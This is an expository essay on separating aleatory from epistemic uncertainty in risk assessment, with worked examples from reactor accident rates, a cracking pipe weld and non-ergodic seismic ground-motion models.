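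Winkler seems to have held a similar view. He thought that the supposed types of uncertainty reflect real practical questions about how to structure a model, assess probabilities, gather information and test sensitivity, and he preferred to address those questions directly. Parry (1996) used a simple example in *The characterization of uncertainty in Probabilistic Risk Assessments of complex systems* to show how separating the two components of uncertainty affects the interpretation of a reactor study's results. The two positions are compatible, since an analyst can address every modeling question Winkler lists and still find Parry's labels convenient.

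### What the theorem leaves to judgment

The theorem describes what follows from exchangeable beliefs but does not justify holding them. Suppose one plant had an accident and then ten clean years, while another had ten clean years and then an accident. Someone who judged the years exchangeable would have to assign both plants the same probability of a future accident. An engineer who knew that the first plant had replaced the faulty part, or that the second was wearing out, should assign them different probabilities.

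*From exchangeability to rational belief* defends exchangeability as a reasonable default when we know of no temporal or causal structure. Schwarz doubts that ideal rationality requires exchangeability even then. If a coin has alternated between heads and tails for 16 tosses, the alternation is arguably likely to continue, but someone with exchangeable beliefs can consider only the totals, eight heads and eight tails. He suggests that we hold roughly exchangeable beliefs because our minds are limited. There are more than 1.1 quadrillion possible series of 50 tosses, and nobody could store a probability for each. Two numbers can be enough to store a simple curve over θ, and we then learn from a toss by adding 1 to one of them.

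The theorem also requires the judgment of exchangeability to extend to series of any length. Suppose an operator receives two valves and knows that exactly one is faulty, but not which. Her beliefs about the two are exchangeable, since each is equally likely to be the faulty one, but no distribution over an unknown fault rate θ produces those beliefs. To make two faulty valves impossible, the distribution would have to put all its weight on θ = 0, and then neither valve could be faulty. Risk analysts seldom face such a clear case, but a plant has a limited life, so treating its years as the start of an endless series is an idealization.

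When SSHAC cited the theorem as a foundation for the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, the National Research Council's panel objected that the theorem explains how to combine the two into a total, but not how to separate them in practice or how to make decisions, and so has no bearing on whether analysts need the distinction. This objection is mostly fair, but the theorem does help separate them, because μ is unique. Once an analyst has settled her beliefs about a particular exchangeable series, those beliefs determine how much of her uncertainty is aleatory and how much is epistemic. The theorem does not determine which events to put in the series.

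### Frequencies that records can test

The seismologists Warner Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan build on this last point in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Marzocchi and Jordan, 2017). They write that all probabilities are epistemic to subjectivists and aleatory to frequentists, and argue that neither view alone makes adequate sense of hazard estimates. Their alternative, set out earlier in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems* (Marzocchi and Jordan, 2014), is for analysts to specify an "experimental concept" separately from the model they want to test. An experimental concept is a collection of data, some observed and some still to come, that analysts judge exchangeable given certain explanatory variables.

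Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan (2021), in *A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting*, use the example of volcanic ash. Analysts record a 1 for each year in which the ash load at a site exceeds some threshold and a 0 for each year in which it doesn't. If they judge the years exchangeable, they can model them as independent events with one unknown frequency, which describes the aleatory uncertainty. Different expert models give different estimates of that frequency, and a distribution fitted to those estimates describes the epistemic uncertainty. Analysts then test the hypothesis that the true frequency is a draw from this distribution. If the record would be very improbable under that hypothesis, they can reject it and conclude that they have made what Marzocchi and colleagues call an ontological error, one that their stated uncertainty did not cover.

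We can apply the same test to the two-rate plant. The probability of five or more accidents in ten years is about 0.02 if the yearly rate is 0.18 and almost zero if the rate is 0.02, so the average is about 0.011. An analyst who saw five accidents would have good reason to suspect that neither rate was right.

Marzocchi and colleagues contrast this with a Bayesian view, which they attribute to Lindley, that all models are wrong and validating them is pointless. Subjectivists need not reject validation. The 0.011 follows from the analyst's own beliefs, and she can treat a surprising record as a reason to look for something she left out. Spiegelhalter, for example, wants people to test their probabilities and assumptions against reality.

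A bigger problem is the shortage of data. Marzocchi and colleagues applied their scheme to Campi Flegrei, a volcano near Naples, but acknowledged that it erupts too rarely for anyone to validate the result within a human time frame. They compared five versions of a model of ash fall at one site. The versions gave inconsistent distributions, which suggested that each understated the uncertainty, so they fitted a wider distribution to the five averages. They knew of no volcanic hazard study that had a proper experimental concept, a complete account of both kinds of uncertainty and enough independent data for validation. Reactor analysts have the same problem with core damage if it happens no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years.

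Their frequencies also depend more on the analyst than they may seem to. If the prevailing winds differ by season, analysts can record winters and summers separately and get two frequencies for the same site. Marzocchi and colleagues accept this and write that judgments of exchangeability define the aleatory variability. De Finetti's theorem is about beliefs, so it does not establish that a true long-run frequency exists either. The reply therefore concedes the third premise, but it shows that records can still, at least in principle, refute a probability that depends on a judgment.

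### Propensities and judgments

A defender of propensities would instead deny the hidden assumption that there is no true probability to estimate, and say that the analyst's number estimates how strongly the plant tends to suffer an accident. This reply is most convincing for radioactive atoms. Half of any large sample of radium-227 decays in about 42 minutes, whatever anyone believes. Schwarz points out that strict followers of de Finetti can't say that radium-227 has a half-life, because they have beliefs only about individual decays. He prefers a milder version, in which people who talk about chances express symmetries in their beliefs but can consistently add that the chances would be the same if their beliefs were different. He suggests that a scientist who arrived at a half-life of 42 years would be mistaken because some starting beliefs are irrational. That brings his version close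 to the evidence-fixed sense of "objective".

Spiegelhalter objects that propensities are practically unverifiable. Schwarz's subtler objection imagines a creator who sets a coin's chance of heads with a dial and then chooses the outcome of every toss. Unless the dial is at 0 or 1, any series of outcomes is compatible with any setting, so it is puzzling that the outcomes could be evidence about the setting. Believers in propensity can answer with a version of the Principal Principle, the rule that belief should follow known chance, but they have to take it as basic. De Finetti derives the same learning rule from exchangeability. This is a limited advantage, because exchangeability needs a justification too.

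The propensity reply doesn't show that the probabilities reported in a risk assessment are propensities. Even if the two-rate plant has a propensity of 0.18, an analyst who doesn't know this still reports 0.10, which is her degree of belief after averaging over the propensities the plant might have.

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, recommends using different names for the two things. In his usage, a frequentist probability is the share of times an event would occur in an endless series of similar situations. It is a quantity in a model, and an analyst can be uncertain about it. A subjective or knowledge-based probability is a judgment and has no true value to be uncertain about. The 0.18 is therefore a frequentist probability, and the 0.10 is a judgment. Aven introduces frequentist probabilities only where an analyst can make sense of the series of similar situations. That is fairly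 easy for a diesel generator that operators test every month. It is much harder when the question is whether a new reactor design contains a serious flaw that nobody has noticed, because the design either has one or doesn't, and there may be no series of similar designs to compare it with.

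## How the split changes with the model and its level of detail

Aven's frequentist probabilities require a series of similar situations, and the analyst has to decide which situations count as similar. The analyst can treat all the diesel generators in a fleet as alike, separate the old ones from the new, or also separate those with cracked fuel lines. This choice sets the model's level of resolution, which is how finely it distinguishes cases, and changes how much of the uncertainty is aleatory and how much is epistemic.

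In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeler sees none. The labels therefore depend on the modeler's expectations and apply within a particular model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still consider the labels useful because they show which uncertainties further work might reduce. They also warn that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and that an analyst who mislabels the uncertainty may miss this dependence.

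Machine learning researchers also make this argument. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) write in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that the distinction is "only meaningful and unambiguous within the confines of a model of analysis". In their example of a coin toss, the uncertainty's label depends on whether the model includes the coin's physical state.

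### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance puts a number on each part. Let *Y* be 1 if the plant has an accident next year and 0 if it doesn't, and let θ stand for whatever the model includes as an unknown fact, such as the plant's yearly accident probability. Then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | θ)] + Var(E[*Y* | θ])

The first term is the variance that would remain if the analyst knew θ, averaged over the values θ might have. The second is how much the expected outcome varies with θ. Haußmann and colleagues call the first term "aleatoric", the usual spelling in machine learning, and the second "epistemic".

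The two-rate plant has an accident probability of 0.10 for next year, so the total variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If its rate is the low one, the remaining variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and if it is the high one, 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476. These average to 0.0836. Both rates are 0.08 away from their mean, so the epistemic term is 0.08² = 0.0064:

0.09 = 0.0836 + 0.0064

Now suppose accidents also depend on a pump seal, which workers replace every January, and that one new seal in five is defective. If the plant has the low rate, the accident probability is 0.10 in a year with a defective seal and zero in a year with a sound one. If it has the high rate, these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.10. Averaged over seals, the yearly probabilities are still 0.02 and 0.18.

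An analyst can add the condition of next year's seal to the unknown facts in the model. The possible accident probabilities are then more spread out, so the epistemic term rises to 0.02 and the aleatory term falls to 0.07. Nobody has learned anything about the plant, and the probability of an accident is still 0.10. It would change only if someone inspected the seal, and finding the seal sound would lower it to 0.05.

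| Unknown facts in the model | Aleatory variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the average probability of 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| The plant's rate | 0.0836 | 0.0064 |
| The plant's rate and next year's seal | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Everything that determines whether an accident happens | 0 | 0.09 |

The last row assumes that the plant is deterministic.

All four models give the same forecast for next year. The models with and without the seal also give the same forecast for any longer series of years, because workers install a new seal each January. If they left one seal in place permanently, its condition would affect every year alike, and the probability of accidents in both of the next two years would rise from 0.0164 to 0.030. An analyst who assumed a permanent seal would be making a new claim about the plant.

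### Random earthquake sources and uncertain faults

The National Research Council's panel compared two models of earthquakes near a site in the eastern United States. In the first, earthquakes strike at random throughout a region at a steady average rate. In the second, they come from faults, but the analyst does not know the faults' number, locations, directions, lengths or stress levels. Seismologists know little about such faults, so averaging over all the possibilities gives about the same mean hazard as the random model.

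However, the fault model represents as ignorance much of what the random model represents as chance. The fractiles, which are percentiles of the epistemic distribution of the hazard, therefore differ greatly between the two models, and even the median changes.

In a simplified case, one analyst is sure that the probability of strong shaking at a site is 0.001 each year. Another thinks there is a 10% probability that an active fault runs nearby, in which case the yearly probability is 0.01, and that otherwise strong shaking can't happen. The mean hazard is 0.001 for both. Every percentile is also 0.001 for the first analyst, but for the second the median is zero and the 95th percentile is 0.01. An engineer who designed for the 95th percentile would therefore use a hazard ten times as high under the second analysis as under the first.

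Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, write that simpler models have larger aleatory and smaller epistemic parts, and that the division does not affect the mean hazard. They want analysts to state how much they have simplified, because otherwise users can't interpret the epistemic range. They also say that the common assumption that the true hazard lies within that range is generally false for highly simplified models, including the usual models of how strongly the ground shakes. In the example, if the second analyst has described the site correctly, the true hazard is either zero or 0.01, and both values are outside the first analyst's range, which is the single value 0.001.

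The two analysts agree on the probability of strong shaking in a single year, but over fifty years the first puts it at about 4.9% and the second at about 4.0%. They differ because a fault that exists in one year exists in all of them. Replacing random sources with uncertain faults can therefore change the forecasts even when the yearly mean hazard stays the same.

### A random weld or this weld

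The split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty can change with the question, even when the physics stays the same. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example of a cracking weld, an engineer can use the same equations and the same distribution of copper content for a randomly sampled location as for a specific one. But the uncertainty about copper content is aleatory for the random location and epistemic for the specific one.

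Some recent engineering papers still define aleatory uncertainty without mentioning a model or a question. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) defines it as the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect knowledge. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) call it a property of the structure that no amount of data can change, and say that epistemic uncertainty belongs to the observer. They credit Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen with stressing that analysts should be clear about their assumptions.

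An example calculation from Li and colleagues shows the difficulty. A structure fails if the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and load follows one with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, so the probability of failure is about 0.0027. That probability describes a large group of structures well, but a finished structure has only one strength. Its failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ if that strength is 50 and about 0.006 if it is 30.

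An engineer who treats the strength of the finished structure as an unknown fact therefore gets a wide distribution of failure probabilities. Its mean is still 0.0027, but its median is 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and only about 3% of the distribution lies above the mean. Li and colleagues are right that data on other structures won't make strengths vary less, but measuring this structure would reduce the uncertainty about its strength. Their account fits the load better, since nobody can measure next winter's strongest wind today. It also fits strength when the question is about structures of a certain type.

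### The same weld under seven labelings

Engineers sometimes say that ambiguous labels don't matter if a study's practical lessons come out the same. Unwin and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested this with their model of a cracking pipe weld. The weld connects a reactor's pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure of the cooling water, to the pipe below it.

The aleatory and epistemic labels are harder to assign in a model like the weld model than in an ordinary PRA, where the failure probabilities of valves and pumps already represent chance. The weld model consists mostly of deterministic equations, so an analyst has to decide whether each uncertain input reflects variability or ignorance.

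Unwin and colleagues tried seven labelings, keeping the distribution of every input the same and changing only whether the program drew the input in the outer, epistemic loop or the inner, aleatory one. The main inputs included the residual stress that welding leaves in the metal, the flow stress (a measure of the metal's strength), and two exponents, one for the timing of cracks and one for their growth. For each labeling, the program made 3,000 outer draws and 3,000 inner draws per outer draw, which gave nine million burst pressures at an age of 60 years.

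| Main inputs in the outer loop | Simulated welds that cracked within 60 years |
|---|---|
| None | 96.1852% |
| All | 96.2612% |
| Residual stress and flow stress | 96.1848% |
| Both stresses and both exponents | 96.1814% |
| Both exponents | 96.1850% |
| Residual stress | 96.1711% |
| Flow stress | 96.1884% |

When Unwin and colleagues pooled all nine million results for each labeling, the share of welds that cracked varied by only 0.09 percentage points between labelings, and the curves of burst pressure were indistinguishable. We should expect this because pooling ignores which loop a draw came from, and they concede that some might find the result trivial. The slightly higher share with all the main inputs in the outer loop is probably sampling error, because the program then drew only 3,000 different sets of those inputs. Even that labeling was not entirely epistemic, since the program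 always drew the crack's starting time and its position around the pipe in the inner loop.

The results changed when they kept the inner and outer loops separate. For each outer draw, they averaged the burst pressure over the inner draws, which gave an epistemic distribution of average burst pressures. These distributions fell into two clusters, depending mainly on whether they treated residual stress as aleatory or epistemic. When none of the main inputs were in the outer loop, there was no such distribution to plot.

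A cautious engineer might rely on the average burst pressure that the weld has a 95% probability of exceeding. That figure varied by more than 30 megapascals between cases, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. Relabeling may not account for the whole range, because the eighth case used somewhat different input distributions.

They also looked for a low percentile that would stay about the same under every labeling. The lowest percentiles were hard to compare because about 17% of the simulated burst pressures were zero, the result when the crack had gone all the way through the wall. The 25th epistemic percentile of the 25th aleatory percentile varied less than the averages did, but still too much for them to call it robust.

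We can learn little about real welds from the exact figures, because Unwin and colleagues often just let an input vary by 10% on either side of its usual value where published information was lacking. But the experiment does show that labels can affect a study's practical lessons. The researchers concluded that anyone who believes in a true conceptual distinction needs a more consistent and defensible basis for assigning the labels.

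### How far evidence and the question settle the split

An analyst can't choose labels freely, because she has to defend the model behind them. The model with the pump seal implies that 60% of accidents happen in years with a defective seal. If seals made no difference, the figure would be 20%, the share of all seals that are defective. Plant staff could check by inspecting the seal after each accident. The dates of the accidents would not help, because the models with and without the seal give every series of accident years the same probability. To test a finer model, analysts sometimes have to record more than the accidents.

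Evidence doesn't always clearly favor one model. In the simplified earthquake example, fifty years without strong shaking would be only about 1% more probable for the analyst who suspects a fault than for the one who assumes a steady rate. In such cases, several models can remain legitimate for a long time. The National Research Council's panel accepted that choosing a class of models makes the split more stable, but asked analysts to explain that choice if the split will affect decisions.

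Once the model and the question are fixed, the split is mostly arithmetic, but the analyst must still choose a measure of uncertainty. Given the two-rate model and the question of whether an accident will happen next year, the variance divides into an aleatory part of 0.0836 and an epistemic part of 0.0064, and nobody can reasonably dispute those numbers. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the right measure depends on the decision and on how serious different errors are. Variance suits someone whose point forecast is penalized by its squared error, and entropy, a measure from information theory, suits someone who reports a probability and receives a logarithmic score. For the two-rate plant, the epistemic share is about 7% by variance and 12% by entropy.

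The split also does not reliably predict how much uncertainty further data will remove, because the aleatory term of 0.0836 is an average over the two possible rates. If the plant's rate is really 0.18, a very long record will leave a variance of 0.1476, which is more than the initial total of 0.09. Bickford Smith and colleagues similarly say that a popular entropy-based split can give a highly inaccurate estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. Haußmann and colleagues add that if the true process lies outside the class of models considered, some error will remain however much data the analyst collects.

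Some disagreements about whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic arise because people have different models in mind. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, explains that "the model" in physics usually means a simulation of the physics and the detector, while in machine learning it usually means the trained function that makes predictions. Epistemic uncertainty in physics is therefore mostly about the underlying physics. In machine learning, it is usually about the parameters of the trained function, which more training data would help determine.

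Ambiguous questions to language models cause a similar confusion. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize an earlier paper for labeling the resulting uncertainty aleatoric while proposing to reduce it by asking the user what they meant. The uncertainty is aleatoric in a model that includes only the original question, but epistemic in one that also includes the user's clarification as an unknown fact.

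Much of the disagreement between the labelings of the pipe weld also comes from asking different questions. An existing weld has its own residual stress, left over from when it was made. If the question is about that weld, residual stress belongs in the outer loop, and each inner average is the expected burst pressure for one possible value of that stress. For a question about welds of this type in general, residual stress belongs in the inner loop, and the average covers welds with many different stresses. The two averages are different quantities, so their low percentiles can differ a lot even when both calculations are correct. An engineer deciding whether one old weld is safe should use the calculation for that weld.

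## Seismic hazard without the ergodic assumption

Seismologists face much the same choice as the engineer with the old weld. They can ask how strongly earthquakes shake sites of a certain kind, or how strongly earthquakes will shake the one site where somebody wants to build. For decades, they answered the second question using the scatter in shaking across all sites of that kind.

### How a ground-motion model describes shaking

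A seismic hazard calculation needs a ground-motion model, an equation that predicts how strongly a given earthquake will shake a given site. Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues (2021), in *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models*, write the usual form as

ln *y* = *f*(magnitude, distance, ground stiffness, …) + δB + δW

Here *y* is a measure of shaking, such as peak ground acceleration, and *f* gives the logarithm of the median prediction. The between-event term δB is the same for all recordings of one earthquake and is positive if that earthquake shook the ground unusually hard overall. The within-event term δW differs from station to station. Both follow bell curves centered on zero, with standard deviations τ and φ, so the total standard deviation is σ = √(τ² + φ²). Because the equation uses natural logarithms, a σ of 0.70 means that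 about two-thirds of recordings lie between half and twice the median.

Few sites have recorded many strong earthquakes, so seismologists fit these models to recordings from similar tectonic regions around the world. Suppose the ground under one station always makes shaking 70% stronger than the model predicts, and the ground under another always makes it 40% weaker. This constant difference between the stations widens the scatter in the pooled data, and the hazard calculation then treats that scatter as random variation from one earthquake to the next at a single site.

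This step relies on the ergodic assumption, that variation across many places can stand for variation over time at one place. Anderson and Brune (1999), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption*, argued that the assumption is wrong to the extent that shaking depends on the ground under a site and the path the waves take to reach it, both of which stay the same from one earthquake to the next.

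### Precariously balanced rocks

*Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, a conference paper in which Anderson and Brune summarize this work, describes a hypothetical site 15 km from a fault that produces only magnitude 8 earthquakes, all of which shake the site identically. Before the first earthquake, the strength of the shaking is unknown, and the ground-motion model gives a median of 0.36 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity) and a σ of 0.43. After the first earthquake, the strength of the shaking in all later ones is known, so the uncertainty was entirely epistemic.

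The usual calculation draws a new value for each earthquake, so almost any level of shaking becomes nearly certain given enough earthquakes. With Anderson and Brune's median and scatter, the probability under this calculation that shaking exceeds 0.85 g in at least one of 100 earthquakes is about 90%. If the shaking repeats exactly, the probability is about 2%, whether there is one earthquake or a hundred. Anderson and Brune contrasted 1.6 g under the usual calculation with 0.87 g under theirs, but both figures are hard to reproduce from their stated median and scatter.

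Their evidence that real sites behave somewhat like the imaginary one came from precariously balanced rocks that Brune had surveyed in the Mojave Desert. He estimated that one at Lovejoy Buttes, about 15 km from the San Andreas fault, would topple at somewhat more than 0.4 g. Such rocks have stood for around 10,000 years, through numerous earthquakes on the fault. Yet a 1996 US Geological Survey map gave shaking of 1.2 to 1.6 g near faults, with an average repeat time of 2,475 years.

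A rough calculation shows why the rocks are informative. With a median of 0.36 g and a σ of 0.43, one large earthquake has about a 40% chance of exceeding 0.4 g, the level assumed here to topple the rock. If the rock has been through ten such earthquakes and the shaking was independent each time, the chance that it is still standing is about 0.6%. If the shaking was identical all ten times, the chance is about 60%, so finding the rock upright favors identical over independent shaking by a factor of about 100.

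But that comparison assumes the median is correct. If the median at Lovejoy Buttes were 0.2 g, the rock would have an almost 60% chance of surviving ten independent draws. Anderson and Brune acknowledged that earthquakes on the San Andreas might shake the ground less than the models predict, and that nobody had firmly established how much acceleration topples a rock. They also considered it possible, though unlikely, that some rocks had survived because of lucky locations. The rocks are good evidence against the high values on the maps, but they can't establish that repeatable site effects are the reason. Seismologists need recordings of several earthquakes at the same station to establish that.

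### Source, path and site terms

By 2010 they had enough recordings to try. Linda Al Atik and colleagues proposed a notation that year which many later studies use, including the overview by Lavrentiadis and colleagues. It adds three repeatable terms to the equation:

ln *y* = *f* + δL2L + δP2P + δS2S + δB⁰ + δW⁰

The first two of these terms describe how earthquakes from a particular location and waves along a particular path differ from the average, and the third, δS2S, does the same for a particular site. The remaining terms, δB⁰ and δW⁰, vary from one earthquake to the next. The combined variance of all five terms should be about the same as that of the original two, because the data are the same and the analyst has only decided which parts of the scatter to treat as repeatable.

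Removing only the site term leaves what seismologists call single-station variability. Ktenidou, Roumelioti and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding single-station ground motion variability and uncertainty (sigma)*, studied it using 691 recordings of 74 earthquakes, with an average of about 33 recordings per station, from a Greek valley near Thessaloniki that has had a dense network of instruments since 1993. Before analyzing the stations, they re-estimated the earthquakes' locations and magnitudes, which changed some magnitudes by as much as 0.7. For peak acceleration, this alone reduced the between-event standard deviation from about 0.43 to 0.29. Roughly a third of the apparently random variation between earthquakes had therefore come from errors in the earthquake catalog. Better information about the ground also reduced the differences between sites by 20–30%.

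In *Repeatable source, site, and path effects on the standard deviation*, Lin, Chiou and colleagues (2011) found that in Taiwan the standard deviation for a single site was 9–14% smaller than the total, and for a single path 39–47% smaller. Holding the site fixed removes 17–26% of the variance, and holding the path fixed removes 63–72%. Most of what the older models treated as chance was thus repeatable, though the ground beneath the station accounted for only part of it.

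A fully non-ergodic model estimates all three repeatable terms. On a grid of 5 km squares, California has about 20,000 points and would need at least 60,000 terms, while existing data sets contain perhaps 10,000 recordings, too few to estimate each term separately. Seismologists therefore assume that nearby places have similar terms, with a correlation that fades with distance. The regression then estimates only about ten numbers, which control the size of the terms and how quickly the correlation fades. Near past recordings, the data justify some confidence in the model's departures from the global average. Elsewhere, the model returns to the average and its epistemic uncertainty is large. *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and Kuehn, 2021) reports an aleatory standard deviation 30–40% smaller than that of an ergodic model.

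These reductions are large, but smaller than Anderson and Brune expected. They had hypothesized that the aleatory standard deviation would be less than 0.15, at least for large earthquakes, whereas a 40% reduction from 0.43 leaves 0.26. However, most of the later recordings come from small and moderate earthquakes, so they don't quite test the hypothesis.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but their proportions are realistic. Suppose a ground-motion model has a total standard deviation of 0.70. Seismologists find that chance variation between earthquakes contributes a standard deviation of 0.45, and a fixed but unknown site effect contributes one of 0.54. (The squares of the standard deviations add, and 0.45² + 0.54² is about 0.70².) Equipment at the site will break if the shaking exceeds three times the pooled model's median.

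If the site effect is *s*, the probability that an earthquake breaks the equipment is

P = 1 − Φ((ln 3 − *s*)/0.45)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve.

| Site | Site effect *s* | Probability of exceeding three times the median |
|---|---|---|
| Any site, before the split (σ = 0.70) | – | 5.8% |
| Average site | 0 | 0.73% |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.54 | 10.7% |
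| One standard deviation below average | −0.54 | 0.014% |

The equipment is almost 800 times as likely to break at the bad site as at the good one, but the ergodic model gives a probability of 5.8% for both. That figure is still valid for someone who doesn't know what kind of site this is, because averaging the probability over all possible site effects also gives about 5.8%.

To keep the arithmetic short, the example attributes everything repeatable to the site. Site effects alone were much smaller in the Taiwanese data than the example assumes, so *s* is better read as representing both the site and the path.

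### Paying for the smaller scatter

If an engineer combines the standard deviation of 0.45, which is the true variability at any one site, with the median from the pooled model, she gets a probability of 0.73%. This is correct only if her site is average. It is about eight times too low if she doesn't know how her site compares with the average, and about fifteen times too low if the site is one standard deviation above average.

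Ktenidou and colleagues warn against this. An analyst may drop the site-to-site part of the aleatory scatter only if she replaces the global median with one for her site and adds the error in her estimate of the site effect to the epistemic uncertainty. With no local information, that error is the full 0.54, and the total is again 0.70.

Local recordings reduce the uncertainty about the site effect fairly quickly. In the worked example, one recorded earthquake would lower its standard deviation from 0.54 to about 0.35, and ten would lower it to about 0.14. With ten recordings, the total standard deviation for a forecast of the next earthquake would be about 0.47. The Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences (2022) at UCLA notes in a report on these models that the smaller aleatory variability comes with epistemic uncertainty where recordings are sparse and with a shifted median where they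 are dense.

Ten recordings of small earthquakes may be less useful for estimating hazard than ten recordings of large ones, though. The California recordings that seismologists often use come from earthquakes of magnitude 3 to 7.2, but most are from earthquakes below magnitude 5 and more than 20 km away. The hazard in the San Francisco Bay Area often comes from faults within 10 km that can produce earthquakes above magnitude 7. Lavrentiadis and colleagues caution that nobody has validated applying source effects from small earthquakes to large ones. Path effects may also differ, because a large rupture sends out waves from many points along the fault.

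Other local uncertainties can offset the reduction in the hazard estimate that comes from the smaller scatter. *Site specific PSHA*, a study of the same Greek valley, found that some steps in a local analysis can raise the estimate enough to do this. The paper calls it unrealistic, for now, to promise that site-specific studies will systematically lower hazard estimates, and suggests that the generic estimates may understate their uncertainty.

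### A fixed unknown and repeated earthquakes

Hazard analysts usually assume that damaging events follow a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a steady rate *r*. The probability of at least one event in *T* years is then 1 − e^(−*rT*). Armen Der Kiureghian pointed out in 2005 that a fixed but unknown quantity makes this formula invalid because it makes the events dependent on one another, just as the unknown accident rate makes the years of the two-rate plant dependent.

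A common shortcut puts the average rate into the formula instead of averaging the probabilities for the whole period. This gives the right expected number of damaging earthquakes but overstates the probability of at least one.

In the worked example, if each of ten comparable earthquakes independently had a 5.8% chance of breaking the equipment, the chance of at least one break would be about 45%. With a fixed site effect, it is about 25%, because the damage is concentrated at the bad sites, where it tends to happen repeatedly.

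The same problem arises for buildings, whose strength and stiffness are uncertain but don't change with each earthquake. In the lecture slides *The Ergodicity Assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, Beck (2024) cites Der Kiureghian and says that averaging over such properties too early violates the assumption of independence. The size of the error depends on how common the damage is. In *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, Beck (2022) says the errors are negligible for small annual collapse rates, but could be significant for minor damage that stops people from using a building, and for probabilities over a building's lifetime. Consistent with this, the shortcut in the example gives 5.7% instead of the correct value of about 5.0% over a period in which one comparable earthquake is expected.

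### Effects on estimated hazard

Small changes in σ have large effects on rare, strong shaking, which lies in the tail of the distribution. *Use of Non-Ergodic Ground-Motion Models for the National Hazard Maps* (2020), a meeting abstract, describes trial applications in California in which σ fell by about 40%. The shaking expected once in 2,500 years rose or fell by up to a factor of two, depending on the site. Lavrentiadis and Abrahamson (2021), in *A Non-ergodic Spectral Acceleration Ground Motion Model for California*, reported that the mean ground-motion level can change by a factor of two to four at moderate to long return periods. When they left the site term unconstrained by local data, the epistemic spread widened and the mean hazard curve flattened, making very strong shaking more probable. The epistemic uncertainty that accompanies a smaller σ therefore affects the mean hazard as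 well as the fractiles.

Hazard analysts have begun to use these methods outside California. *Non-ergodic ground motion model using small-magnitude ground motion data* (2026) applied one to a site in Slovenia and obtained a smaller aleatory standard deviation and a steeper hazard curve than the ergodic model gave. The US Geological Survey's *Ground-motion aleatory-variability models for Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands* (2026) keeps separate standard deviations for differences between earthquakes, differences between sites and the remaining scatter at a single station. Zeng, Petersen and colleagues (2025) are working on a similar partition for the US national hazard model and trying to predict the repeatable parts from mapped properties of the Earth.

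Where recordings are scarce, seismologists can train these models on simulated earthquakes. In *Scalable Gaussian Process for Learning Non-Ergodic Ground Motion Model from Physics-Based Simulations*, Zhao, Lavrentiadis and Asimaki (2026) used about 207 million simulated recordings at 335 sites in Southern California. They calculated the damage that a magnitude 6.7 earthquake on the Puente Hills fault, under Los Angeles, would do to a synthetic power network. Their model closely reproduced the results of the full simulations. Ignoring local effects biased the damage estimates considerably.

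### What records can test

Station records can show whether a site's effect really stays the same from one earthquake to the next.

Suppose the stations in the worked example each have 33 recordings, like an average station in the Greek valley. If all the scatter were random from one earthquake to the next, it would largely average out at each station, and the stations' average deviations from the model would have a standard deviation of only about 0.12. With fixed site effects, the standard deviation would be about 0.55. A single station can also provide evidence. After one earthquake produces shaking there above three times the median, the probability that the next comparable earthquake does the same remains 5.8% under the ergodic model but is about 32% under the model with a fixed site effect.

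Independent measurements also suggest that the repeatable terms reflect physical effects rather than a statistical artifact. Baltay, Hanks and Abrahamson (2017), in *Uncertainty, variability, and earthquake physics in ground‐motion prediction equations*, found that the source terms around the San Jacinto fault in California correlate with stress drop, a measure of how much stress an earthquake releases. They also linked the site terms to how strongly the ground near a station absorbs the waves.

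Anderson and Brune went further and used their thought experiment to argue for an "absolute standard", under which aleatory uncertainty covers only what changes at a site from one earthquake to the next. They disagreed with SSHAC and the National Research Council's panel, who considered the split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty dependent on the model. The standard settles how to classify site and path effects, but not the rest. Zhao and colleagues divide their remaining scatter into a part that a perfect statistical model could eliminate and a part that is "intrinsic to the stochastic rupture process". The second part comes from a program that generated an average of 84 random variations of how each rupture might slip. In a real earthquake, the slip depends on stresses along the fault, which a finer model could represent as unknown facts.

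The standard also depends on the question being about one site over time. Someone writing a building code for sites not yet chosen could treat site effects as aleatory, like the copper content of a randomly sampled weld, but would still have to assume that each site's effect stays the same over time.

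## Reducibility by feasible data collection as a working definition

Anderson and Brune classified an uncertainty by whether its source changes from one earthquake to the next. Many engineers, including Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, instead classify it by whether anyone can reduce it. Their definition refers to a "possibility" of reducing the uncertainty but doesn't specify how much effort that may take. A stricter working definition calls an uncertainty epistemic only if the analyst sees a feasible way to reduce it, with data or a better model.

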